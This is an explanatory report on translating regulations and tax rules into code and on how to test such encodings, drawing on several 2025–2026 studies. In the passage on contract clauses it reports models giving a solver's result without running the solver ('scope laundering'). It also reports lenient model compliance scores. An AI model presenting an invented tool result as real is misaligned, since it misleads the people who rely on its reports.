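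Official answers differ in their legal force, and an encoding should reflect that. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding. Harmonised technical standards are voluntary, but a system that meets one is presumed to conform to the Act once the EU's Official Journal has listed the standard. This implication runs only from meeting the standard to presumed conformity. An encoding that treats the two as equivalent would report a breach whenever a company meets the Act in some other way. An encoding also needs to record which version of the guidance it uses, because guidance changes. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) describe the Act as a form of regulatory learning, in which experience gradually refines what authorities expect.

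If no authority has set a threshold for a vague term, an engineer may pick one. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which translates traffic rules into Prolog, models could paraphrase "reasonable distance" but could not assign it a threshold without outside data or a policy decision. A two-second gap to the car ahead is easy to test, but it may be too short on ice and longer than necessary in slow traffic. Such a threshold does less harm if the team records it as its own choice, with the reason and the name of whoever approved it. It is also safer to use it to trigger human review than to make the final decision, because a person then checks borderline cases.

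A team can also encode several readings and compare the results. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) rules out any formula so strict that a provider would build more than an ambiguous statement requires, and any formula so weak that it guarantees less than the statement does. The readings between these limits remain possible. For article 5(1)(g), a developer could check a product against both the broad and the narrow version of the police exception. If both allow it or both ban it, the ambiguity doesn't matter for that product. The two versions give different results for SecureBio's system, so the developer should consult a lawyer or change the system.

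Always building to the strictest reading avoids the need to compare versions, and it works when strictness costs only money, but some provisions protect interests on both sides. A hospital may breach a duty to keep records by deleting them at the earliest possible date, or a duty to erase them by waiting. The number of versions to compare doubles with each ambiguity that has two readings, so three such ambiguities give eight encodings and ten give 1,024.

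Past decisions can sometimes help choose between readings. Bae mentions a study of Italian electoral law in which applying competing readings to the 2022 results produced different sets of elected deputies, and one reading reproduced the official outcome. Bae applies the same idea to a contested transitional provision in Korea. An organisation can use this method to learn which reading the authorities have followed, though a court could still reject that reading.

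The remaining option is to have a person interpret the term in each case. Witt and colleagues' coders did this for phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", marking the input with an asterisk and a note that somebody had to interpret it. Often nobody can settle the question in advance, because the answer depends on facts that don't exist yet. Australian courts can't rule on it beforehand either, since the constitution lets them rule only on an actual right, duty or liability. The program can still handle the rest of the provision, and a reviewer can see from the asterisk where judgement is needed. But each case takes an expert's time, which is why companies would like a model to make the judgement instead.

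### How well models match experts' judgements

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge compliance with five articles of the AI Act, which cover risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision. The team instructed the model to make a third of them compliant and to build violations into the rest.

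Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated how likely each system was to comply, from 1 to 5. Three of them rated each excerpt. Ten models then received the same excerpt and article, and the team compared their scores with the median of the three human scores. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Agreement with the median (1 is perfect) | Average distance, in points | Average bias, in points |
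|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median for 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weaker models tended to be too lenient, which is more dangerous than being too strict for a company that relies on them. The smallest OpenAI model, o3 mini, gave a higher score than the experts for 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one for only 1.7%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its scores less accurate on every other measure.

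These are good results for models more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. Any improvement would be hard to measure precisely because the experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they gave one credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two of the six experts, one consistently harsh and the other lenient, account for much of the disagreement. Without them, agreement rises to 0.786.

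Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are different statistics, and a median is steadier than any single person's score because it removes outliers, so the higher figure doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than the experts. The median may also be wrong. When Marino and colleagues wrote, no court had interpreted the Act and the technical standards were still in preparation, so agreement with the median means agreement with how a few trained people read the text in September 2025.

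The task was also easier than a real assessment in some ways. A model had planted the violations, each excerpt concerned a single article, and nobody had to ask the developers follow-up questions. The experts found the excerpts plausible, with a median score of 4 out of 5, but real documentation may have unintentional gaps. *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts* (Cappelli, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a compliance tool, which experts found useful for preparing an audit but weaker on highly technical questions and those involving several regulations.

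### Whether evaluative standards can be encoded at all

According to Bae's summary, Yermukhametova and colleagues (2026) argue that encoding is an act of interpretation and that open-textured standards are hard to encode. If they are right, any fixed test for "reasonable" or "appropriate" would replace the standard with something else, and stronger models or more guidance would not solve the problem.

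*Metis AI* (2026) gives a philosophical version of the argument, drawing on Hart and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Software needs operational definitions, but people disagree about what concepts such as fairness require, and that disagreement is part of the concepts. A community's continuing practice, rather than the text of a rule, determines how the rule applies to a new case, and a program can't contain practice that develops after it is written. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that terms such as "reasonable" and "material" are deliberately vague to leave room for context and changing norms.

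German hospitals may provide certain treatments only if they perform a minimum number of them, and health insurers can refuse a hospital on the ground of "justified substantial doubts". Bae reports that across four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the minimum that were still entitled to provide the treatment rose from 34% to 64%. A program fitted to the early decisions would have refused many hospitals that insurers later accepted. The rise suggests that insurers' judgement changed, but the hospitals' circumstances may have changed too.

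The philosophical argument is too broad. If practice alone determines how a rule applies, that is as true of "a rotor diameter above 2 m" as of "reasonable", yet engineers apply the rotor threshold without difficulty. How hard a term is to apply depends on how settled the practice is, and this varies even within one law. *Implementing Computational Law* counts data protection as a field suitable for code, but the GDPR has both a 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, which a program can check, and a duty to erase data "without undue delay", which somebody has to judge. Teams therefore need to sort the law term by term rather than by field.

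The best reply is to have a program check legal reasoning, since it can't decide what is reasonable. *Closing the Loop* points out that even open-ended reasoning has features that software can verify. A program can check that an argument addresses every factor the law requires, takes them in the right order and draws valid conclusions from its own premises. For fair dealing under the Australian Copyright Act, it wouldn't decide whether a student's copying was fair, but it could reject any assessment that skipped one of the five matters in section 40. That would be useful because two of Witt and colleagues' three coders left one out.

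Such a check doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning, since someone could mention all five matters and still give them absurd weights. A list of factors may also be open-ended. Section 36(1A) of the same Act lists matters that courts must consider when deciding whether a person authorised an infringement, but introduces them with "include", so courts can consider other matters too. The program should therefore require the listed matters but accept an assessment that also relies on others.

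## Translations that are too literal or assume too much

A restaurant posts a "No dogs" notice because noisy pets have been disturbing its customers. A blind man comes in with a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey. A literal reading of the notice would keep out the guide dog and let in the monkey. Interpreting it as a ban on disruptive animals would reverse both results, but the notice doesn't mention disruption or monkeys.

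A translation of a regulation can follow the wording so literally that it misses what the wording is meant to do, or interpret it so liberally that it adds assumptions the text doesn't contain. A reviewer who corrects one of these errors can easily introduce the other.

### Relabelling contract clauses by strict logic

ContractNLI, a dataset built from 607 real non-disclosure agreements, pairs clauses with statements and labels whether each statement follows from the clause (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The original labels reflect ordinary legal interpretation. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled a sample by formal logic. Under this approach, a statement *H* follows from a clause *P* only if *P* ∧ ¬*H* can't be true, conflicts with it only if *P* ∧ *H* can't be true, and is otherwise neutral.

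The stricter definitions changed 109 labels:

| Original label | Strict label | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

Relabelling changed 109 labels, which is either 27% or 22% of the examples, because the paper describes 400 relabelled examples but its totals add up to 500. The new label was neutral in 89 of the 109 cases, which means the original reader had relied on something the clause doesn't state.

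One clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This bars uses for purposes the agreement doesn't mention only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the parties may have agreed on the purpose by email instead. The strict label therefore reflects a real gap in the inference.

Another relabelling is harder to defend. A clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed", and Wang and colleagues give the label "neutral" to the statement that confidential information may include spoken information. Strictly, the statement follows from the clause only if speaking is a way of disclosing. Few lawyers would dispute that, and an encoder who didn't assume it would leave out conversations that the clause plainly covers.

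The strict labels are sometimes too literal themselves, so a model that matches them may still misread the law. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.627. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed from the clause or needed one more assumption.

### Right answers that don't come from the formulas

Wang and colleagues had five models label the clauses using three methods. In the direct method, the model read the text and chose a label. In the other two, it first translated the clause and the statement into logical formulas. Then either the model predicted a solver's result or an actual solver, Z3, computed it. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

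| Model | Direct | Model reasons over formulas | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When the models wrote formulas and then did the reasoning themselves, Claude improved a lot and Qwen and Llama improved a little. The longer instructions don't explain Claude's gain. When the models received the same instructions but had to answer with a label immediately, all five did worse than with the plain direct method, and Claude fell to 53.2%.

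The answers in the middle column often didn't come from the formulas, even though that column looks like the best way to use a model. The prompt called for the result of running the solver, and the models produced one without running any code. In many cases, a model output an entailment or a contradiction when the real solver, run on the same model's translation, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the invalid outputs.

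A model's answer can be more accurate than a solver's but reflect the translation less faithfully. Suppose a clause forbids the recipient to disclose information to third parties, and the statement to test is that the recipient may not do so. The model writes `discloses` in the formula for the clause and `shares` in the formula for the statement. When asked for the result, the model correctly answers "entailment" because it treats the two words as synonyms. The solver treats them as unrelated and returns "neutral", which counts as an error. But a company that runs these formulas will do so without the model's knowledge of English, so its program will miss a violation recorded as `shares`. The solver's error reveals this fault in the translation, which the model's correct answer hides.

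The size of the gap between models and solver is less certain. The solver's score counts invalid code as a wrong answer, and 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid after three rounds of repair. Some disagreements may also come from errors in turning formulas into code. Claude's published figures conflict, because the solver's 74.5% accuracy on its translations implies errors in 25.5% of cases, but the paper's breakdown by error type adds up to only 12%. If the breakdown is right, the solver was correct about 88% of the time and did better than Claude's own reasoning.

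Translating the text into logic mostly replaced errors from unsupported assumptions with errors from missing ones. When GPT-OSS read the text directly, it gave a firm answer where the right one was neutral in 25.2% of cases, and answered neutral where the text supported a firm answer in 7.6%. With the solver, these figures were 8.2% and 25.2%. The other four models shifted the same way.

Some unsupported assumptions remained because models also wrote them into the formulas. For example, one clause requires each party to return all materials on request, but the formulas generated from it added permissions and duties that outlast the agreement. A solver can't detect these additions, since it treats every formula it receives as true, so it can produce a valid proof of something the contract doesn't provide.

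Wang and colleagues suggest a remedy for missing assumptions but haven't yet tested it. The solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that turns "neutral" into a firm answer, and a lawyer would accept or reject each one. For the first clause above, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. To catch invented assumptions, somebody has to trace each formula back to words in the text instead.

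### Encodings of the GDPR that run correctly and misstate the law

A translator has more ways to add or lose meaning in a regulation than in a single contract clause. In the GDPR project by Nguyen and colleagues, one AI agent invented a case under a given article and wrote a rule and a list of facts for it. Four other agents scored the result from 0 to 100, and the drafting agent revised it until the average exceeded 70. Out of 400 results that passed, human annotators picked 120 that looked clear, and a legal expert reviewed their assessments.

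Encodings worked well where a right depends on a short list of explicit conditions. Even this selected group, however, contained rules that were logically coherent but legally wrong. The study gives no count of these errors, so it shows what kinds to expect but not how common they are.

Some encodings included a balancing test where the law doesn't allow one. The right to object to direct marketing is a simple example of an absolute right. Once a person objects, the company must stop using their data for it, whatever its reasons. For some other uses of data, the same article lets the company continue if it has compelling grounds. A single rule that applies this exception to all objections would give marketers a defence that the GDPR denies them.

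Translations also made narrow exceptions too broad. In one invented case, a manufacturer hires an occupational health provider to assess its machine operators. A GDPR exception lets health professionals process medical data for this purpose. The manufacturer's personnel department then asks for the underlying results, including anxiety scores and medication use. The encoding applied the exception to the whole health programme, so it also allowed the personnel department's request. The exception covers only the provider's work, so an encoding has to test it separately for each organisation and each purpose.

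A third error made a right depend on an identity check. The encoding listed `identity_verified` among the conditions for data to concern a person. If a customer named Nina asks a fitness app to transfer her data to a competitor, this rule gives her no right to the transfer until the company has checked her identity. Legally, she has the right from the start, and the check only determines when the company can safely act on it. Software using the faulty rule might close her request as unfounded when it should ask her for identification. Kimi K2.5 made a similar error with the unfair-terms directive when it turned a rule about proof into a condition of protection.

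### When a missing fact decides the case

The encodings also handled duties badly when the breach is a failure to act, partly because the program uses negation as failure, which treats any fact missing from its list as not established. An established exception defeats the rule even if all the conditions hold.

Take the GDPR's duty to report a data breach to the authority, where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A thief steals a laptop with unencrypted customer records. Ten days after the company learned of the theft, its file on the incident contains nothing about a report. Two encoders write a rule for "the company violated its duty":

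| | Encoding A | Encoding B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | A breach occurred; the company has known for over 72 hours; **the authority was not notified** | A breach occurred; the company has known for over 72 hours |
| Exceptions | Risk is unlikely | Risk is unlikely; **the authority was notified** |
| Facts in the file | A breach occurred; the company has known for over 72 hours | The same |
| Result | No violation | Violation |

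The two rules mean the same thing in English, but their encodings give different results here because the file doesn't show whether notification took place. Encoding A can't establish its third condition, since the company's inaction left nothing to record, and so it clears the company. Encoding B can't establish the exception and reports a violation.

Encoding B fits this duty better, because the GDPR requires a company to be able to show that it complied. Encoding B can still be wrong if the company sent the report but kept no copy. A safer program would have a third result, "unknown", and prompt for proof that the report was sent.

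Missing facts can distort a test as well. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the agent meant to extract facts sometimes extracted none when the expected answer was "false". A rule fails automatically when it has no facts, so the output matched the expected answer without any legal reasoning.

### Whether models read rules more literally than people

Several recent experiments suggest that models are strict formalists. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done. None of their changes to the prompt made GPT-4o behave like the judges. In an April 2026 lecture described in the University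 of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner reported that models also made no mistakes in applying rules about which jurisdiction's law governs a case, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes erred.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while laypeople and legal professionals balanced the two. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide.

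This kind of formalism is hardly a fault in translating regulation, because an encoding shouldn't excuse a company for being likeable. The experiments measure how willing a model is to depart from the law out of sympathy or fairness, not whether it understands a rule's purpose.

The restaurant example comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025), which tests the latter. The study used stories in which someone breaks a rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated from 1 to 7 whether the person had broken the rule. Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings, including on new stories written after the models' training data ended. In a second experiment with four newer, smaller models, the typical correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings was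 about 0.91.

The models may still lean towards the wording. On the older stories, breaking a rule's wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points and every model's ratings by more, in one case by about 4.2. On the new stories, it raised people's ratings by 2.78 points and the models' by roughly 2.6 to 3.5. More reasoning doesn't seem to make models more literal. Three of five recent models gave the wording about the same weight at every level of reasoning effort, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave it less as effort increased.

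Other results suggest that models can read rules too broadly. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested models as judges of general principles for AI behaviour, such as minimising existential risks to humanity. Most models leaned towards broad interpretations by default, although most leaned towards narrow ones for some principles, including one against toxicity and racism.

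In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people to put numbers on evaluative terms, for example by saying how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also favoured companies and the government more than people's did, which is worrying in a tool that a company uses to check itself.

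The most relevant evidence for compliance work concerns exceptions. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean support dialogues. In 36 cases, the client only indirectly described circumstances that an exception covered. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. GPT-5.4 nano was literal about 90% of the time, and two Gemini models about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was literal in 78% of verdicts when the rules were in Korean and 65% when they were in English. Repeating a request usually gave the same verdict.

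These findings don't support a general claim that models interpret rules literally, because the results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead a model to a completely different interpretation, so a result from a single prompt deserves little trust. Nunes and colleagues' main finding is more reliable because it held across four system prompts and a reversed rating scale. In all these experiments, models applied or interpreted a rule, and they may behave differently when they encode one. A team can test this by having its own model encode a few provisions whose wording and purpose lead to different results.

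### Signs a reviewer can look for

Many of these errors leave traces in the encoding itself, which a reviewer can spot before running a full test.

| Sign | Possible error | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| "Verified", "approved" or "proved" among the conditions of a right | A procedural step has become part of the right | Set it to false and see whether the program delays the request or denies it |
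| An exception that doesn't specify who may use it, or for what | The exception is too broad | Pass the same data to a second organisation |
| An input whose name begins with "no" or "not" | A missing fact changes the result | Leave the input blank |
| A legal phrase copied whole into a yes-or-no input | The encoding leaves the hard question to whoever fills in the form | Have two people answer it for the same case |
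| A condition or number with no source in the provision | The translator has added an assumption | Find its source, or record who chose it and why |

Another sign is a requirement that tests for a document where the law requires a result. Article 7 of the GDPR requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' cases, the list of facts reduces this to `consent_record_kept`. The company in that case plans to store only the time of each consent, not the version of the text the user saw. This record would pass the test, but the company couldn't use it to show what anyone had agreed to. A better requirement is that the company can produce, for any user who receives advertising, the exact wording shown, the choice made and the time.

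A test for the AI Act might take the same shortcut by checking only whether the provider of a high-risk system has a risk management plan, although the Act also requires measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. A reviewer can expose the problem by replacing the plan with an empty template that has the right title. If the template passes, the test checks only for paperwork, and anyone who cares only about passing can exploit that. Sometimes the law does require the document itself. Article 30 of the GDPR, for example, requires organisations to keep a written record of how they process personal data, so the right test is whether the record exists and contains the details the article lists.

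## Testing whether a translation is right

A reviewer can find particular errors by reading an encoding line by line. An organisation that wants to rely on the encoding also needs to know how often it gives the legally correct answer, which requires a standard to compare its answers with. Researchers have used five kinds of standard.

| Standard | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Reference encoding | A misreading that both encoders share; a different but defensible reading counts as an error |
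| Expert ratings | Omissions that the experts don't notice |
| Another model's judgement | Errors that both models tend to make |
| Official or established calculator | Bugs and approximations in the calculator; inputs that nobody tries |
| Independent records | Mistakes by the people who made the decisions; facts that the records leave out |

Reference encodings, expert ratings and model judgements all depend on a person or a model reading the same text as the encoder. If both misread it in the same way, the encoding gets a perfect score despite the error. Expert raters also tend to judge what an encoding includes and overlook what it omits. GPT-4o's requirements for the right of access, for example, mostly passed a legal expert's review but left out about three quarters of the requirements on the experts' list. A model that grades an encoding may also make the same unsupported assumption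 as the encoder, of the kind Wang and colleagues found, and so approve the encoding.

Calculators and records avoid this problem because their results don't depend on the encoder's reading. But they exist for few areas of law and contain errors of their own.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Most studies report the share of cases in which an encoding and the standard agree. That share can be high for a useless program, as with the wind-turbine rule from Graus, where only one of the sixteen input combinations creates a duty to notify. Three faulty programs would score as follows:

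| Program | Overall agreement | Right when there is a duty | Right when there is none | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no duty" | 15 of 16 (94%) | 0 of 1 | 15 of 15 | 50% |
| Forgets the North Sea exception | 15 of 16 (94%) | 1 of 1 | 14 of 15 | 97% |
| Tests for a rotor of at most 2 m | 14 of 16 (88%) | 0 of 1 | 14 of 15 | 47% |

The first two programs have the same overall agreement but clearly different balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for the two possible answers.

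In real use, the first program could do much worse than 94%. Most people who ask about a turbine probably plan to generate electricity on land, and many of them will have the duty.

Bae found the same problem in 7,845 real decisions on whether German hospitals perform enough of a treatment to keep providing it. A program that always answers "entitled to continue" agrees with 91.7% of the decisions but catches none of the 648 refusals. A rule that compares a hospital's numbers with the legal minimum agrees with slightly fewer decisions, 89.8%, but catches 85% of the refusals.

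Some errors also cost more than others. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* estimates the cost of using a tax system from the real-world penalties taxpayers face for mistakes. A company could do the same for the turbine duty by comparing the fine for a missed notice with the time it takes to send an unnecessary one.

### What Korean companies disclosed

Bae's main study, from November 2026, uses independent records to grade encodings of the Korean rules on small and medium enterprises. Listed companies in Korea state in every annual report whether they qualify as small or medium enterprises. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements, one per company per year, from 1,677 companies for the financial years 2015 to 2023. Companies claim the status in 66% of the statements, so a program that always answered "yes" would agree with that share.

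Bae wrote an encoding by hand and added provisions one at a time, starting with the size limits and the grace period, which gives a company that outgrows the limits three more years. Bae then added the transitional provision that let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018, and finally a rule that a company can use the grace period only once.

| Provisions in the encoding | Agreement, all years | Agreement, 2015–2017 | Agreement near the revenue ceiling |
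|---|---|---|---|
| Size limits and grace period | 87.8% | 83–86% | 73.5% |
| Plus the transitional provision | 88.9% | 89–90% | 75.7% |
| Plus the once-only rule | 89.1% | 89–90% | 76.8% |

Over all nine years, leaving out both provisions lowers agreement by only 1.3 points, which a reviewer could easily dismiss as noise. Almost all of that drop comes from the three years when the transitional provision applied. Agreement is also much lower for companies within 20% of their revenue ceiling, whose status is most sensitive to the rule. A single average hides both patterns, so it makes sense to report agreement by period and separately for cases close to a threshold.

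Some errors don't lower agreement. When Bae applied the higher revenue ceilings of 2025 to the earlier years, for which they were wrong, 3.5% of the decisions on company size changed. Agreement between the size test and the disclosures still rose slightly, from 85.3% to 85.8%, so a team that chose between versions of the law by this measure would have picked the wrong one.

The full encoding still disagrees with the disclosures in 1,183 cases. Bae examined a sample of 60. About a third of the disagreements seem to come from rules on ownership by larger groups, which the encoding leaves out, and about a quarter from grace periods that companies had used before the data begin. Most of the disagreements therefore seem to come from missing facts rather than misread law, though Bae had no ownership data to confirm this.

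Company errors may also explain part of the gap. The statements are self-assessments that auditors don't check when they audit the accounts, and a company can misread the law or copy last year's sentence. So 89% agreement doesn't mean that the encoding is wrong 11% of the time.

### A clause with two readings

The disclosures also provide evidence on a clause that no court or ministry has interpreted. The transitional provision has a second paragraph, under which the companies it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the article on the grace period. This could bar them from the grace period only while the protection lasts, in which case a company that was still too large in April 2018 would get three more years, or it could bar them permanently.

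The two readings give different answers for 189 statements by 78 companies. The disclosures match the stricter reading, which allows no further grace period, in 130 of these statements and the more generous reading in 59. Of the companies, 51 mostly follow the stricter reading, 26 mostly follow the more generous one, and one is evenly split.

Bae gives a good reason to take the 130 seriously. A company that says it has lost the status gives up tax, procurement and financing benefits, so it is unlikely to say so carelessly. By contrast, nine companies kept claiming the status in every year the readings differed. Eight of them repeated word for word what they had written while the protection still applied, which looks more like habit than a considered reading of the clause.

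Still, companies can't settle what a law means, and the result was sensitive to small errors in the data. Bae used a program to extract each company's status from its report, and the first version got about 2% of the labels wrong. With those labels, the split was nearly even, at 104 to 113. The errors barely affected the overall agreement, but they affected the split more because so few cases bear on the question. Bae later checked all 189 statements by hand and found no errors in those clear enough to decide.

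Bae is not a lawyer, and the hand-written encoding is one person's reading. A practising lawyer who reviewed its main interpretive choices also preferred the stricter reading of the clause but recommended presenting both readings.

### The same programs graded twice

Bae then had four models write the Korean rules as Python functions, with different selections of the law to work from. Each function received two grades, one against Bae's encoding and one against the disclosures. These are the averages for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

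| Law supplied to the model | Agreement with Bae's encoding | Agreement with the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Fullest retrieved bundle, with transitional provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Three main provisions, in the right version | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| No law | 93.9% | 86.6% |

A perfect copy of Bae's encoding would score 100% in the first column and 89.1% in the second. Gemini scored 98.9% in the first, so it reproduced Bae's reading almost completely, including any errors or omissions. It scored 89.0% in the second, but most of that shortfall comes from Bae's encoding and from the records, so treating it as Gemini's error rate would be misleading.

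The choice of standard also changes how much retrieval seems to help. The full bundle scores 2.1 points higher than the three main provisions when measured against Bae's encoding, but only 0.6 points higher against the disclosures. Some of this drop comes from the scoring itself, because wherever Bae's encoding is wrong, a translation that matches it more closely loses points against the disclosures.

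Before collecting the main results, Bae decided that the full bundle would count as better than the three main provisions if it won for at least three of the four models. It didn't do so in any of the 14 tests, which compared two groups of companies, year by year, against both standards. In eight tests it won for one or two models, always Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Haiku 5.5, and in the other six it won for none. The study doesn't support a general claim about the best way to supply the law, but the right provision made a large difference to some models. For companies under the transitional provision in 2015, Opus's functions agreed with 93.5% of disclosures when it had the bundle and 34.8% when it had only the main provisions.

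Gemini did much better without the transitional provision, but for the wrong reason. The list of inputs included whether a company had held the status before 2015, which matters only because of that provision. Gemini used this input to start an ordinary grace period, which happens to give the same answers through 2017 but can give different ones from 2018. Test cases from 2015 to 2017 alone therefore could not have revealed that the function relied on the wrong provision. When Bae removed the input, Gemini's agreement with the disclosures for the protected companies fell from 77.7% to 50.6%.

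### Tax programs and calculators

Independent answers are easiest to find for income tax, because governments, companies and researchers already maintain programs that calculate it. *TaxCalcBench* (July 2025) tested models on 51 US tax returns, with all the necessary information supplied. The best model calculated fewer than a third correctly. Models used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and misjudged eligibility.

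Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had newer models write a tax program instead of calculating each return themselves. The model writes one function for each box on the official forms, following the tax authority's instructions. The team runs the program on example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares the boxes. Where a value differs, the model rewrites that function. Once repairs are finished, the team freezes the program and tests it on TaxCalcBench returns, which accountants wrote and which played no part in the repairs. These are the shares of returns for the 2025 tax year with every box right:

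| Model | Calculates directly, with web search | Writes a program once | Repairs the program freely | Repairs it box by box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

GPT-6's perfect score is strong evidence because the test returns were new to the program. The comparison with direct calculation is less exact. Judging from the percentages, the team probably graded direct answers on 50 returns and programs on 40, so some of the difference could come from which returns were included. Repair doesn't always help. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-6's first program got every return right, but the program it produced through free repair got 86.3% right.

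The 2024 results also vary greatly depending on whether boxes or whole returns are counted. After box-by-box repair, GPT-5.5's program filled in 91.4% of boxes correctly but got only 35.3% of returns entirely right. One faulty function, for the refund box, caused an error in the return of every taxpayer who was owed a refund.

A program can pass every test return and still have errors in parts that no return reaches. The test returns for 2025 used 93% of the boxes but only 73% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take depending on the facts. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and had an AI coding tool either prove that each matched the reference program for every possible input or find an input where they differed. The tool proved 43 equivalent and found differences in the other seven. Six were Opus's errors, and one was an error in the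 reference program, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the instructions specify $200,000.

Tax forms are also easier to translate than most regulations because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute, split it into small steps and written instructions for ordinary taxpayers. Han and colleagues chose tax forms for this reason. They found that models can translate such instructions very accurately, but they didn't test whether the instructions follow the statute.

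Established calculators need checking too. One of Bae's smaller studies graded model-written functions against TAXSIM, a calculator maintained by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. For a single 66-year-old with wages of $589,370 and interest of $3,630 in 2023, the tax is $173,949.50 according to the official figures. TAXSIM returned $176,593.00 because it mixed amounts from 2022 and 2023. For earlier years, TAXSIM reduces one tax exemption smoothly as income rises, whereas the statute reduces it in steps. Functions that correctly followed the statute's steps therefore lost points.

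Checking against a second calculator adds less evidence when it isn't independent of the first. According to Bae, the Axiom Foundation compares its encoded rules with both TAXSIM and PolicyEngine, an open-source tax model, by default for a single tax year. Rules Foundation validates AI-written encodings of statutes against the same pair. But PolicyEngine reports that it and TAXSIM have compared their results across thousands of households since 2021, which led to a formal partnership. This has probably made both more accurate, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two calculators whose developers had never consulted each other.

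### Metamorphic tests

Often nobody knows the right answer for a case, but people know how the answer should change when one fact changes. A metamorphic test checks for that change. If a single turbine on land has a duty to notify, moving it into the North Sea should remove the duty. The program that always answers "no duty" fails a test that requires the answer to change.

*An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to US income tax. Blind taxpayers get a larger standard deduction, so a blind person should not owe more than a sighted person in otherwise identical circumstances. A program can be tested this way without knowing the correct tax for either person. However, the paper's formula requires the blind person to owe strictly less, so a correct program would fail the test when both people owe nothing.

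Simple comparisons between a program's outputs can miss systematic errors. Suppose the first $11,600 of taxable income is taxed at 10% and the next part at 12%. Someone with $20,000 of taxable income owes $1,160 plus $1,008, or $2,168. A program that wrongly charges 12% on everything returns $2,400, but it still passes a test that checks whether tax ever falls as income rises.

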